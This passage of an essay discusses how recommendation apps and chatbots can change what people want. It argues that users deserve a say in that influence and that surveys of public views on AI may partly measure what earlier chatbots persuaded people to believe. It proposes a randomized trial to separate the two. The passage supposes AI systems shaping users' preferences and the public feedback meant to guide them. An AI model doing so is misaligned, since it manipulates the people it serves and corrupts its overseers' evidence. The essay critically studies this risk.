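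Asking the reader afterwards whether she is glad of the change isn't enough, because the change may have altered the standard by which she judges it. Asking her beforehand isn't enough either, since she may turn down the poetry only because she has never read any. The app could at least warn her that a year of clips tends to make people angrier and more eager for clips, and let her choose. She might still choose badly, but she would have a say in how the app shapes her. The case for doing this assumes that people are entitled to such a say, whatever they turn out to prefer.

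The same influence can affect public consultations. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, and some ask them about moral questions. A later survey of what people want from AI will therefore partly measure what earlier AI systems have taught them to want. Researchers could estimate this effect by giving a chatbot to randomly chosen volunteers for several months, withholding it from the rest, and comparing how the two groups' answers change. Without such a comparison, if agreement with the Model Spec rose from 80 to 90 per cent, researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had listened to the public or its chatbots had persuaded people to agree.
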